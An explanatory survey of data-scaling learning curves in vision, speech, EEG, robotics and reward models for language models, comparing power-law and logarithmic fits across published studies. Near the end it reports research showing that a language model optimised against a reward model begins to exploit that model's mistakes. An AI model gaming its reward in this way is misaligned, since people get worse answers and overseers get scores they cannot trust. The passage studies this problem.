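where C is the computation spent on training, and a, b, c and d are fitted constants. The constant c is an error floor, and d allows for the fact that even a model with almost no training gets some answers right. The curve describes the best result at each level of computation, with the researchers free to choose the network size, the dataset and the training length. It followed a plain power law over a more than hundredfold range and flattened at both ends. The team found the same shape on public ImageNet-21k data with 1 to 13 million images. None of this gives the gain from adding images to a fixed network, for which the tables above are the better guide.

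More human labels for the test task shrink the differences further. When the team fine-tuned the 303-million-parameter network on all of ImageNet, instead of ten pictures per category, its best scores were 85.6%, 88.0%, 88.0% and 88.5% for the four dataset sizes. A hundredfold increase in weakly labelled images added 9.3 points to the accuracy of a classifier trained on 10,000 human-labelled examples, but only 2.9 points to that of a network fine-tuned on more than a million.

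### Tests that stop improving early

Part of the flattening on ImageNet comes from the test's official labels, under which many reasonable answers count as wrong. Mahajan and colleagues showed five people the apparent mistakes of their best model, a network pretrained on 3.5 billion images, and counted an answer as correct if at least four of them accepted it. This raised the model's accuracy by about six points, to 90.4%.

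*Scaling Vision Transformers* reports nearly equal scores for three generations of Google networks on a relabelled version of ImageNet. Big Transfer scored 90.5%, the earlier Vision Transformer 90.7% and the new network, with 1.8 billion parameters, 90.8%. The gap was much wider on ObjectNet, a harder collection of photographs, where Big Transfer scored 58.7% and the new network 70.5%. A researcher who saw only the relabelled ImageNet scores might have concluded that progress had stopped.

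Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, studied this pattern across more than 4,800 experiments at Google. Most of the networks were Vision Transformers that other researchers had trained for their own purposes, on JFT-300M or ImageNet-21k. The team compared each network's accuracy on its pretraining task with its accuracy on more than 20 other image tests. For the best networks, the relationship followed

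transfer error = k (pretraining error)^α + e

where k, α and e are constants that differ from test to test. As pretraining accuracy rose, each further improvement brought a smaller gain on the other tests, and several tests stopped improving altogether. Microscope images of bowel tissue and aerial photographs of land use levelled off early. Accuracy at recognising car models flattened more gradually.

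The floor e can't come only from wrong or ambiguous test labels, because it fell when the researchers supplied more labelled examples of the new task and changed when they switched pretraining datasets. They traced it to a mismatch between the pretraining task and the new one. The network's last layers gave the most useful outputs for ImageNet, which resembles JFT-300M, but layers about halfway through worked better for the tissue images. Later layers respond to finer distinctions, such as those between car models or dog breeds, which are of little use in telling tissue types apart.

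These results have a direct consequence for learning curves. Abnar and colleagues also ran controlled experiments on 2% to 100% of JFT-300M, with four network sizes and three training lengths. On each test, the scores fell along a single curve whichever of the three they varied, so more data seemed to help only by raising pretraining accuracy. Suppose the pretraining error follows a power law, c n^(-β), for n images. Substituting this into the formula above gives

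transfer error = k c^α n^(-αβ) + e

which is a power law with an error floor. Pretraining could therefore improve steadily with more data while accuracy on another task levelled off.

The exact floors are less certain than the levelling-off itself, which also appears in the controlled experiments. The floors describe a network with 100% accuracy on its pretraining task, which is out of reach when a fifth of the pretraining labels are wrong. Researchers had also tuned most of these networks to do well on ImageNet, so better settings might have raised the scores on less popular tests. Pretraining accuracy is also an imperfect guide to accuracy on other tasks, because a stronger penalty on large values in a network's final layer sometimes lowered pretraining accuracy but raised accuracy elsewhere.

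### One hundred billion captioned images

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) extended the range to 100 billion web images, ten times the largest such collection previously reported. The labels were the page title and the alt text, a short description that website authors attach to a picture. Training adjusted one network for images and another for text so that matching pairs gave similar outputs. Together, the networks can classify a picture without further labelled examples by finding the category name that fits it best.

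The Google DeepMind team compared the full collection with random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs. Every model processed 100 billion pairs in total, which meant 100 passes over the smallest dataset, ten over the next and one over the largest. The table shows the largest model's accuracy in per cent.

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no labelled examples | 70.4 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
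| COCO, finding the picture for a caption | 35.1 | 39.7 | 40.7 |
| COCO, finding the caption for a picture | 51.4 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
| Famous landmarks, no labelled examples | 51.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Bird species, ten examples each | 58.4 | 60.9 | 63.7 |
| Location of household photographs (Dollar Street), ten examples each | 35.4 | 40.9 | 46.3 |

Going from 1 billion to 10 billion pairs raised accuracy on ImageNet by 4.0 points, and going to 100 billion raised it by another 0.7. On Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, the same two steps raised accuracy at identifying where the photographs were taken by 5.5 and 5.4 points. Over this range, accuracy on Dollar Street grew almost exactly with the logarithm of the number of pairs, while the same model had nearly stopped improving on ImageNet.

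The team found that going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs brought a statistically significant improvement across tests of cultural and geographical variety, but not across the conventional tests, which mostly feature subjects common on Western websites. Both groups had exceptions. Bird species, a conventional test, gained slightly more from this tenfold increase than from the previous one, while landmarks, a test in the varied group, gained much less.

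Languages followed a similar pattern. Rare languages such as Telugu, Swahili and Maori improved more than common ones, and the difference grew with network size. Telugu pages make up about 0.036% of the collection, or roughly 360,000 pairs in a sample of a billion and 36 million in the full set. English was already plentiful in the billion-pair sample.

Besides adding data, the researchers raised the share of seven rare languages to 1% each, which improved accuracy considerably in those languages and lowered it slightly in the common ones. They also tested the usual practice of using another model to keep only pairs whose text matches the picture well. A filtered set of 5 billion English pairs did better on the conventional tests and worse on the varied ones than an unfiltered English set of the same size. Filtering seems to discard some of the unusual material that makes very large collections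 useful.

The flat ImageNet result doesn't prove that 10 billion pairs are enough for common subjects. Training made only one pass through the largest dataset, and the Vision Transformer experiments showed that a large collection may need long training before it gives better results than a smaller one. The team tried to allow for this by estimating where each model's error would level off with unlimited training. On ImageNet, the estimates were 24.5% for 10 billion pairs and 23.3% for 100 billion, a somewhat larger gap than the measured one but still small.

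The networks were also modest, with up to about 600 million parameters. Wang and colleagues argue that a network that was too small would have done worst on rare subjects, but their networks improved most on those. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because larger networks had steeper curves on ordinary ImageNet categories in the Instagram experiments.

The advantage of the larger datasets mostly disappeared when the researchers used a mid-sized version of the image network in PaliGemma, a model that describes pictures and answers questions about them. They trained PaliGemma further on pictures and text, then fine-tuned it on a range of tasks. With the image network frozen, the average score was 73.6 after pretraining on 1 billion pairs, 72.7 after 10 billion and 73.9 after 100 billion. Training the image network as well gave 75.1, 73.7 and 75.3. Using a hundred times as many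 weakly labelled images raised the average by at most 0.3 points, less than the unexplained drop at 10 billion pairs.

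## Learning curves in speech, translation, medicine and other fields

Most of the image experiments varied the number of weakly labelled pretraining images and then tested the networks on a different task. In language, speech, medicine and robotics, researchers more often varied the number of examples of the task itself, which is closer to what someone paying for labels wants to know. These studies report power laws more often than logarithms, and several suggest that the variety of the examples matters as much as their number.

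### A billion words with free labels

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, tested programs that choose between words people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Nobody has to label the data for this task by hand, because in well-edited text the writer's own word is the right answer. Banko and Brill could therefore collect a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the task. They trained four simple programs on increasingly large portions of this text, tested them on a million words of the Wall Street Journal, and averaged the accuracy over ten sets of confusable words.

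Banko and Brill used the term "log-linear" for two different quantities. Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of the number of words, all the way to a billion, which is the logarithmic law. The size of what the programs had stored formed a straight line on a plot with logarithms on both axes, which is a power law. They fitted no formula to either. Hestness and colleagues later cited the same experiment and thought the error appeared to follow a power law.

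More text improved accuracy much more for some word pairs than for others. For "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 96.2% with a million labelled words to 98.8% with a billion, or about 0.8 points per tenfold increase. For "among" and "between", it rose from 81.8% to 90.2%, or 2.8 points per tenfold increase. If both trends continued, the first pair would reach 100% at about 28 billion words and the second at about 3 trillion. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the logarithmic law for "then" and "than" was close to the point where it had to fail.

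The remaining mistakes also suggest that the curve would bend. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill sorted a sample of the errors that one program still made after training on the full billion words. In 57% of them, the informative word nearby had never appeared in the training text, so more text might help. In 42%, the nearby words that the program used could not settle the choice, however much text it had seen. These errors give a rough idea of the lowest error rate that a program with those inputs could reach.

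The companion paper also shows that results from a small dataset can easily mislead. The learning curve seemed to be flattening out when plotted on a linear axis up to a million words. But the worst program trained on about 20 million words was more accurate than the best one trained on a million. The simplest program, which only stored the words immediately before and after the gap, was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion.

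Banko and Brill also tried adding automatically labelled text to their training data. They trained ten classifiers on a million correctly labelled words, used them to label more text, and kept the cases on which all ten agreed. Accuracy on "then" and "than" reached 97.2% when they drew these cases from 100 million words, but fell to 95.9% with 500 million, slightly lower than with the correctly labelled words alone.

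### How Baidu measured its power laws

Hestness and colleagues used a more careful procedure on several tasks. They shuffled each dataset and split it into subsets, each roughly twice as large as the last, spanning a hundredfold to thousandfold range in size. They tested every model on the same held-out examples. For the smallest subset, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error. For each larger subset, they estimated how much bigger the model should be, trained a range of candidates and kept the best. In most cases they also searched again for a good learning rate and batch size. The project took about 50 years of graphics-processor time.

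Every task followed a power law over part of the range. The table puts the exponents for the tasks with labelled data into more practical terms.

| Task | What counts as an error | Exponent | Error removed by 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German-to-English translation | Wrong word or piece of a word | 0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
| ImageNet, top-1 | First choice wrong | 0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
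| ImageNet, top-5 | All five choices wrong | 0.488 | 67% | 4 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong character | 0.299 | 50% | 10 times |

The full translation dataset had 4.5 million sentence pairs. If the power law continued, halving the error from there would take about a billion pairs. Speech appears to need a much smaller proportional increase in data, since halving the error would take the team from about 12,000 hours of transcribed audio to 120,000.

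The translation exponent is the least certain of these, because the team got it by projecting the curve forward. Translation models of fixed size had much larger exponents, 0.36 for one with 17 million parameters and 0.30 for one with 48 million. But those curves had an error floor, so their exponents describe only how quickly the error approaches that floor. A model near its floor gains almost nothing from more data, even if its exponent is large, so exponents from formulas with and without a floor are not comparable.

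Changing the model's design raised or lowered the whole curve but barely altered its slope. Two quite different speech models had exponents of 0.299 and 0.296. Hestness and colleagues concluded that researchers could compare designs on small datasets and expect the ranking to hold on large ones. But the ranking of Banko and Brill's programs changed as the data grew. Those programs differed from one another more than Baidu's neural networks did, and the one that fell to last place used less of the surrounding text than the others. Rankings may hold only among similar models.

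### Guessing, learning and levelling off

A flat stretch in a learning curve can be hard to interpret. In the Baidu team's three-part sketch of such a curve, it could mean either that the model is still guessing or that it has reached the error floor. The team reached that floor only on toy problems.

In the speech experiments, smaller models stopped benefiting from more data sooner. A model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. A model with 87 million parameters stayed close to the best results for much longer. A company that had tested only the smallest model would have wrongly concluded that transcripts beyond the first 170 hours were not worth paying for.

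Hestness and colleagues found that poor settings could also keep models at the level of guessing, even with enough data to learn from. To tell whether a model has reached the lowest possible error, they suggest comparing it with people who have the same information. If people make fewer errors, the model can probably still improve, although more data alone may not be enough.

### The dispute over the logarithm

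Hestness and colleagues give only one sentence to the 2017 Google study by Sun and colleagues. They write that it showed image classification accuracy improving with data "but curiously" concluded that the improvement was logarithmic. They also misdescribe the evidence, because Sun and colleagues based the logarithmic claim on detection and segmentation scores.

Both descriptions could be right for the data they cover, because the two teams measured different things over different ranges. Baidu's curves show how much a team can gain from more labels for its own task if it also enlarges and retunes its model. Google's curve shows the effect of adding weakly labelled pretraining images while the network and the number of passes through the data stay the same. Baidu's largest ImageNet subset had 800 pictures in each of 1,000 categories, or about 800,000 in all, whereas Google's smallest subset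 had 10 million.

Baidu's design is much better for determining the shape of a curve, because it has more points and the model's size and settings are less likely to distort them. Its image exponent, 0.309, is also large enough to distinguish a power law from a logarithmic one. At that exponent, an error of 80% falls to 39% after one tenfold increase in data and to 19% after another, so the second gain is half the first, whereas a logarithmic law would make them equal. The translation exponent gives a weaker test, because each gain is only about a quarter smaller than the last.

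On Baidu's largest subsets, the error tended to lie above the power law. The team attributed this to poor settings or insufficient model size and, for its language models, closed much of the gap by increasing the batch size and learning rate. That supports the explanation, but the law is harder to refute if any departure from it can be blamed on untried settings. The team also did not compare its power laws with logarithmic fits, so its results don't show how much worse a logarithm would have done.

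### Speech beyond 12,000 hours

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) describes Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts, a dataset 57 times larger than Baidu's. The data came mostly from the English-speaking internet, and the transcripts are weak labels, some of them badly wrong. To measure the effect of the amount of data, the researchers trained a medium-sized version of the model on subsets and ended each run when its results on held-out data stopped improving.

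| Hours of audio | English, word error rate | Many languages, word error rate | Translation into English, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5 | 92.4 | 0.2 |
| 6,811 | 19.6 | 72.7 | 1.7 |
| 13,621 | 14.4 | 56.6 | 7.9 |
| 27,243 | 12.3 | 45.0 | 13.9 |
| 54,486 | 10.9 | 36.4 | 19.2 |
| 681,070 | 9.9 | 29.2 | 24.8 |

The same models, trained on the same audio, improved along a different curve in each of three tests. In the multilingual test, each doubling of the data up to 54,000 hours removed about a fifth of the errors, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.34. Translation was useless below 7,000 hours and then gained five or six BLEU points with each doubling, which is close to a logarithmic law. The English error rate fell steeply at first but had nearly stopped falling at the largest amounts of data.

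None of these trends continued to the full dataset. Extending the power law beyond 54,000 hours would give a multilingual error rate of about 16%, but the measured rate was 29.2%. Extending the logarithmic line for translation would give a BLEU score of about 40, but the model reached 24.8. Over the whole range, the translation scores look like an S-shaped curve, though the middle section from 7,000 to 54,000 hours would look like a straight line on its own.

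OpenAI's researchers suggested that the models may have been too small or trained too briefly to use so much data, or that speech recognition may be nearing the limit of what larger datasets can improve. The first explanation seems likely for the multilingual test and for translation, where larger models kept improving. It also fits the Baidu results, since the subset experiment used a single model size. The second is more plausible for English, because professional transcribers did better than the best Whisper model by only a fraction of a percentage point on 25 recordings.

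The paper also gives a learning curve across languages within one trained model. The error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in a language's hours of transcribed audio. With both quantities on logarithmic scales, hours explained 83% of the variation in error rate between languages. In the subset experiment, an eightfold increase was enough to halve the error, possibly because the larger subsets added audio in every language at once, so each language could also benefit from the others.

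Comparisons between languages are weaker evidence than experiments on subsets because languages differ in more than the amount of data. Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean did worse than their hours of training data predicted, and the researchers suspect that this was partly because of their scripts and their distance from European languages. For translation, hours explained only 24% of the variation. Welsh had a BLEU score of only 13 despite 9,000 hours of supposed translation data. Most of those recordings were English audio with English captions, which the software had misidentified as Welsh.

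### When more of the same speech stops helping

In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter model on 11,250 to 360,000 hours of public speech data in 150 languages, doubling the data at each step. The subsets up to 180,000 hours were random samples of the same collection. Results improved for most languages, but many soon levelled off, and some got worse. The researchers think similar languages may interfere with each other, as Chinese seemed to do with Cantonese.

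The last doubling added 180,000 hours from a different collection, YODAS. Results for Korean, Polish and Dutch had hardly improved between 22,000 and 180,000 hours, but they improved a great deal with the new data. Chen and colleagues concluded that adding data soon stops helping if it doesn't also add variety.

This reading is reasonable, but the final step changed both the amount and the kind of data. A model trained on 90,000 hours from each collection would have separated the two effects. The team also used the same settings for every model, so poor tuning or the fixed model size could explain some of the saturation. Still, the extra hours alone probably don't explain the improvement, because three doublings of the original data had done so little for these languages.

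A much larger model, with 18 billion parameters, gained less from the same addition. Increasing its training data from 180,000 to 360,000 hours left its error rate unchanged on standard Mandarin (4.8%) and English (2.0%) tests. The rate fell from 7.5% to 7.2% on a Japanese test and from 15.2% to 15.0% on a Korean one. The smaller model's improvement was on a different test, so model size may not be the only reason for the difference.

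Hours of audio per language explained only about half the variation in accuracy on the same test sentences, less than they had for Whisper. Chen and colleagues point to differences in recording conditions and spelling. Spanish and Italian, whose spelling closely follows pronunciation, often needed less audio than English or French to reach a low error rate. Model size, by contrast, explained about 95% of the variation in error rate within a single language. For the 50 languages with the least audio, average word error fell from 59% to 45% as the model grew from 1 billion to 9 billion parameters.

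Larger models were hardly better at translating Japanese into English, because the training data contained only one hour of it. *OLMoASR* (2025), a project to build an open dataset on Whisper's scale, argues that the composition of a speech dataset plays a central role in how well models cope with unfamiliar recordings.

### Brain recordings and medical diagnosis

In medicine, each example may require a volunteer or patient, a machine and an appointment. In *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding*, Mauricio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) asked whether it is better to record more people or to record each person for longer. EEG measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The team trained five models on four public datasets. Two were large clinical collections in which the models had to tell normal recordings from abnormal ones. The other two covered sleep stages in 118 people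 and imagined movements in 109.

The researchers varied the number of people and the amount of recording per person separately, and always tested on people the model had not seen. They then fitted a power law with one term for people, one for recording time and an error floor:

loss = A (recording per person)^(-α) + B (people)^(-β) + floor

Here loss is the cross-entropy. The team fitted the formula to results from 10%, 25% and 50% of the available people and used it to predict those at 75% and 100%. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the typical prediction error was below 0.1. An error of 0.1 is not always small, because random guessing between normal and abnormal gives a loss of only 0.69. But on one of the clinical collections the errors were between 0.01 and 0.03, so the formula predicted the effect of doubling the number of people very well.

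The fitted constants are much less reliable than the predictions. On the other clinical collection, the exponent for the number of people ranged from 0.34 to 1.99 depending on the model. On the collection with the best predictions, four models had a fitted floor of zero, which would mean perfect and fully confident diagnosis with unlimited data, while the fifth had a floor of 0.49. Formulas with such different floors can still agree over a single doubling. The results also conflict with Baidu's finding that a model's design does not change the exponent, and with its advice to compare designs on small datasets. One model did worse than most of the others with a quarter of the people in the movement dataset, but soon became competitive as the number grew.

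On both clinical collections, half the people and 40% of the recording time gave at least 90% of the improvement that Mauricio and colleagues observed. For most models, once there were enough people, longer recordings added very little, so they recommend recording more people. Their own check supports this only modestly, because one model's accuracy usually changed little when they varied the number of people but kept the total recording time fixed.

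Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity*. At Meta, they combined eight datasets containing 2.3 million brain responses, recorded over 498 hours from 84 volunteers looking at pictures. The label for each response was the picture on the screen, represented by an existing image model's output. A decoder predicted that output from the brain signal, and its score was the correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

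Decoding improved with the logarithm of the amount of recording and showed no plateau. Nearly all the gain came from more data per person, and adding people helped little. The labels were free, but the team estimates that recording cost $263 an hour for EEG and $1,093 an hour for the most powerful brain scanner in the study.

The two studies probably disagree because they tested different things. Mauricio and colleagues needed a model that works on people it wasn't trained on, as a diagnostic tool must. Banville and colleagues trained decoders for particular people, adapting part of the network to each person, and tested them on new pictures. More recordings of the same person help with that task. Seven of their eight datasets also had ten people or fewer, so they had little chance of detecting a benefit from adding more people.

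Some biological datasets do not follow these trends. Mauricio and colleagues cite work by Denadel and colleagues in which the performance of single-cell models tended to level off as pretraining data grew.

### Robots that learn from demonstrations

For a robot that learns by imitation, a labelled example is a demonstration, in which a person performs the task and the recorded movements serve as the right answer. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports an experiment with more than 40,000 demonstrations and over 15,000 test runs on real robots. People recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper. The main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. Testers scored each step of the task in rooms or with objects that were not in the training data.

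The researchers trained robots with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 different objects, rooms, or object-room pairs. The shortfall from a perfect score followed a rough power law in each case. With six points per curve, they judged that they could not justify adding an error floor to the formula. In their longest extrapolation, they predicted that the mouse task would need 1,191 object-room pairs to reach 99% of the maximum score. They did not test this prediction, and an error floor of only 1% would put that score out of reach.

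Performance followed a different curve as the number of demonstrations grew. When the team kept the rooms and objects fixed and increased the demonstrations from 64 to about 6,400, performance levelled off after about 800 demonstrations. On logarithmic axes, the correlation between the number of demonstrations and the remaining shortfall in performance was -0.62 for one task and -0.79 for the other, where a perfect power law would give -1. More rooms helped even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same.

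Four people spent one afternoon recording 50 demonstrations in each of 32 settings for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Robots trained on these demonstrations succeeded in about 90% of attempts in new settings. Recording several thousand more demonstrations in the same 32 settings probably would not have raised that rate much.

Demonstrations are slow to collect, so several newer projects pretrain robots on first-person video of people working with their hands, using the hand movements as labels. *EgoScale* (2026) used between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of such video and found that the loss on 2,000 held-out episodes fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of hours, a fit that explained 99.8% of the variation. *Motus2* (2026) reports a similar pattern for video from paired cameras, with four dataset sizes between 2,000 and 20,000 hours.

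These are among the cleanest logarithmic curves in any field, but they cover at most a twentyfold range, over which a shallow power law can look almost the same. They also measure how well a model predicts human movements, not how well a robot performs. *EgoScale* reports that its robots improved as the loss fell. In the demonstration study, however, prediction error often did not match performance on the real task, so the researchers relied on human testers.

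*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) measured success rates on real robots after pretraining models with none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of 7,831 hours of human video. Every model had the same robot data, demonstrations for the final tasks and number of training steps, so longer training could not explain the gains, as it could in Google's 2017 experiment. The first quarter of the video raised success rates substantially, and each further quarter raised them again. But each model made only 80 attempts, 20 at each of four tasks, and with so few, chance alone can easily move a success rate by five percentage points. The steady rise is therefore better evidence that more video helped than of the exact shape of the curve.

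## Human feedback for language models

A language model learns to write by predicting the next word of unlabelled text. This pretraining makes it fluent but doesn't teach it to follow instructions, so developers train it further on labels from people. Some labels are demonstrations, which are answers people write for the model to imitate. Others are comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers written by a model.

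Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (*WebGPT*, 2021) used both demonstrations and comparisons to train a question-answering system at OpenAI. They collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people looking up answers in a text-only web browser, because a pretrained model hasn't learned the browser's commands. A model that only imitates people is unlikely to become much better than they are, so the team also collected about 21,500 comparisons. Judges preferred the finished system's answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

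A comparison doesn't tell the language model what to write. Developers first use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The gap between two scores stands for the probability that a person would prefer the first answer:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^-(first score - second score))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if one scores a point higher, its chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices as well as possible. Developers can then have the language model write many answers and keep the one with the highest score, or use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on comparisons of summaries. Judges preferred the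 resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only on demonstrations.

More human comparisons can improve both how often the reward model picks the answer people prefer and how good the language model's own answers are.

### A logarithmic fit for comparisons

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an explicit formula for the reward model's accuracy. Crowdworkers chatted with language models at Anthropic and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. For reward models trained on these choices, the team found

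accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. This is a logarithmic law in both quantities. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but its appendix elsewhere gives log(64) as about 4.2 and log(10)/400 as about 1/174. Both are true only of natural logarithms.

With natural logarithms, ten times as many comparisons add about 3.5 percentage points to accuracy, and twice as many add about one. According to the formula, a reward model with 100 billion parameters reaches 72% with 80,000 comparisons. To reach 80%, it would need roughly 17 million, about 200 times as many. With base-10 logarithms, it would need 17 billion.

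The estimate of 17 million also depends on the curve staying logarithmic far beyond the data, since the team's main collection had fewer than 100,000 helpfulness comparisons. If the curve were instead a power law with the same accuracy and slope at 80,000 comparisons, reaching 80% accuracy would take about 43 million.

Bai and colleagues also found the formula less reliable on other data. Accuracy followed a less regular trend when they mixed in comparisons from conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies. The results "look quite different" on the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, where behaviour changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with several billion. Bai and colleagues suggest this may be because a model with 6 billion parameters wrote the summaries.

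The gain from more comparisons also differs between tasks. Doubling the comparisons added about 1.8 points to the accuracy of the WebGPT reward model, about 1.1 points to that of the summary model and 1.0 point in the Anthropic formula. The gains per tenfold increase are about 6.0, 3.7 and 3.5 points. WebGPT had the fewest comparisons, about 16,000 for training, so its steeper slope could mean that the curve flattens as data grows. But its judges could also check the answers against references, which probably made their choices more consistent and easier to learn from.

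### More labels or more training

Bai and colleagues trained each model for one pass over the data and tracked its accuracy along the way, rather than training separate models on subsets of different sizes. The number of training steps therefore grew with the number of comparisons, as it did in Google's 2017 image experiment.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) included the control that the image experiment lacked. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no better results than one pass, but one pass over four times as many comparisons did much better. For reward models, the improvement seems to come from the extra labels and not from longer training. To save money, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges, so the labels were more consistent than people's would be.

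The same study shows the flat beginning of an S-shaped curve. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size from 3 million to 3 billion parameters did little better than chance. The Anthropic formula would give the largest of them an accuracy of about 64% at 2,000 comparisons. One likely reason for the difference is that Bai and colleagues first trained their reward models on comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, so the models had learned something about good answers before training on the crowdworkers' choices.

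### When the judges disagree

A reward model can't predict people's choices perfectly if people disagree with one another. In the summary project, the hired judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. At Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of the comparisons they both judged.

These rates give a rough estimate of the highest possible accuracy. If each judge independently has the same probability of picking the answer most people prefer, agreement of 77% implies that this probability is about 87%, and agreement of 63% implies about 76%. Even a reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single judge's choice no more often than that. If the limit is 76%, the Anthropic model could not reach 80% with any number of comparisons.

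The true limit on accuracy is probably higher. About 20 people produced most of the Anthropic data, so a reward model could learn their particular tastes, even where another judge would disagree with them. The researchers also suspected that their sample of 320 comparisons was unusually hard, because the reward model scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. Even so, this much disagreement makes it risky to extend the logarithmic line by eight points.

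### Millions of comparisons

By 2025, researchers had datasets large enough to test what happens at the sizes the Anthropic formula calls for. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs of answers from public sources, many already labelled by language models. People checked a small part of the collection, and language models then labelled more of it, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The team trained reward models on the result, used them to help filter the rest automatically, and kept 26 million pairs.

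In a test on an earlier version of the collection, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the team's initial reward model. With filtered pairs, the score kept rising as the dataset grew. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 of the filtered pairs, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. The flat curve for unfiltered pairs therefore did not show that the model had learned all it could from comparisons.

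The 12 million pairs may have been useless because so many of their labels were wrong. When the team reversed the labels on some of the discarded pairs and added them to the final training set, the average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

Human checking was the most valuable part of the filtering. In a smaller experiment, filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, while those who also had detailed guidelines, search engines and AI assistants raised it by 3.2. The annotators labelled a different set of pairs under each procedure, and differences between the sets could account for up to 0.6 points. This could explain the 0.4-point gain, but the 3.2-point gain is too large to be due to chance.

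In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and, instead of using annotators, treated the answer with more votes as the preferred one. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these weak labels and measured the models' loss on 12 test sets as the number of pairs grew.

The shape of the curve depended on the type of test. On tests containing answers that looked good but had errors or missed the point, the loss fell as a power law at every model size. On tests with a correct answer, such as mathematics and programming, the largest model improved steadily, the smallest didn't improve at all, and the middle one got worse on some of the harder tests. On tests of people's general preferences, the loss soon stopped falling or rose, regardless of model size.

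Length is part of the explanation. Voters usually preferred the longer answer, and the models learned this early in training, when they were right on 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won but on only 57% of the others. Accuracy on those others then grew with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. As the models came to rely less on length, they began to disagree with judges who liked long answers. Correcting for style showed that the 72-billion-parameter model was better than the 7-billion one on most of the preference tests, but more training pairs still brought no improvement. Wang and colleagues do not settle why, but they suspect that forum voters and the test judges also differ in other preferences.

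Training on the forum votes first still helped the model learn from other comparisons. The team trained the 72-billion-parameter model on preference datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs, with and without the earlier StackExchange stage. On a programming test, that stage added 8.6 points with the smallest dataset, 2.9 with the middle one and 1.3 with the largest. The forum votes helped most when carefully made labels were scarce, much as pretraining on images helped object detectors most when they had few hand-drawn boxes.

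### How much better the answers become

A more accurate reward model is useful only if it leads to better answers. Gao and colleagues showed that as a language model changes to earn higher scores from a reward model, its answers get better at first and then worse, because it begins to exploit the reward model's mistakes. K, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from their starting values. Keeping the highest-scoring of 16 answers gives a K of about 1.8, and keeping the highest-scoring of 8,192 gives about 8.

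More comparisons reduced this problem, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. The greatest improvement in true reward, they argue, grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is now the limit on how far the model may drift.

The proof treats choosing an answer as picking the best of many random draws. Suppose that the true reward of each possible answer comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and reveals nothing about any others. If a fraction p of all answers would suit a given prompt, the model can at best choose the top one among about 2pM answers. The highest of many draws from a bell curve rises very slowly with their number. The best of 100 is typically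 about 2.5σ above the average, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9σ. In general, the improvement can't exceed

σ √(2 log(1 + 2pM))

The limit on drift is similar. Keeping the best of N answers requires a drift K of roughly log N, and no method with drift K can gain more than σ√(2K). The lower of the two limits applies.

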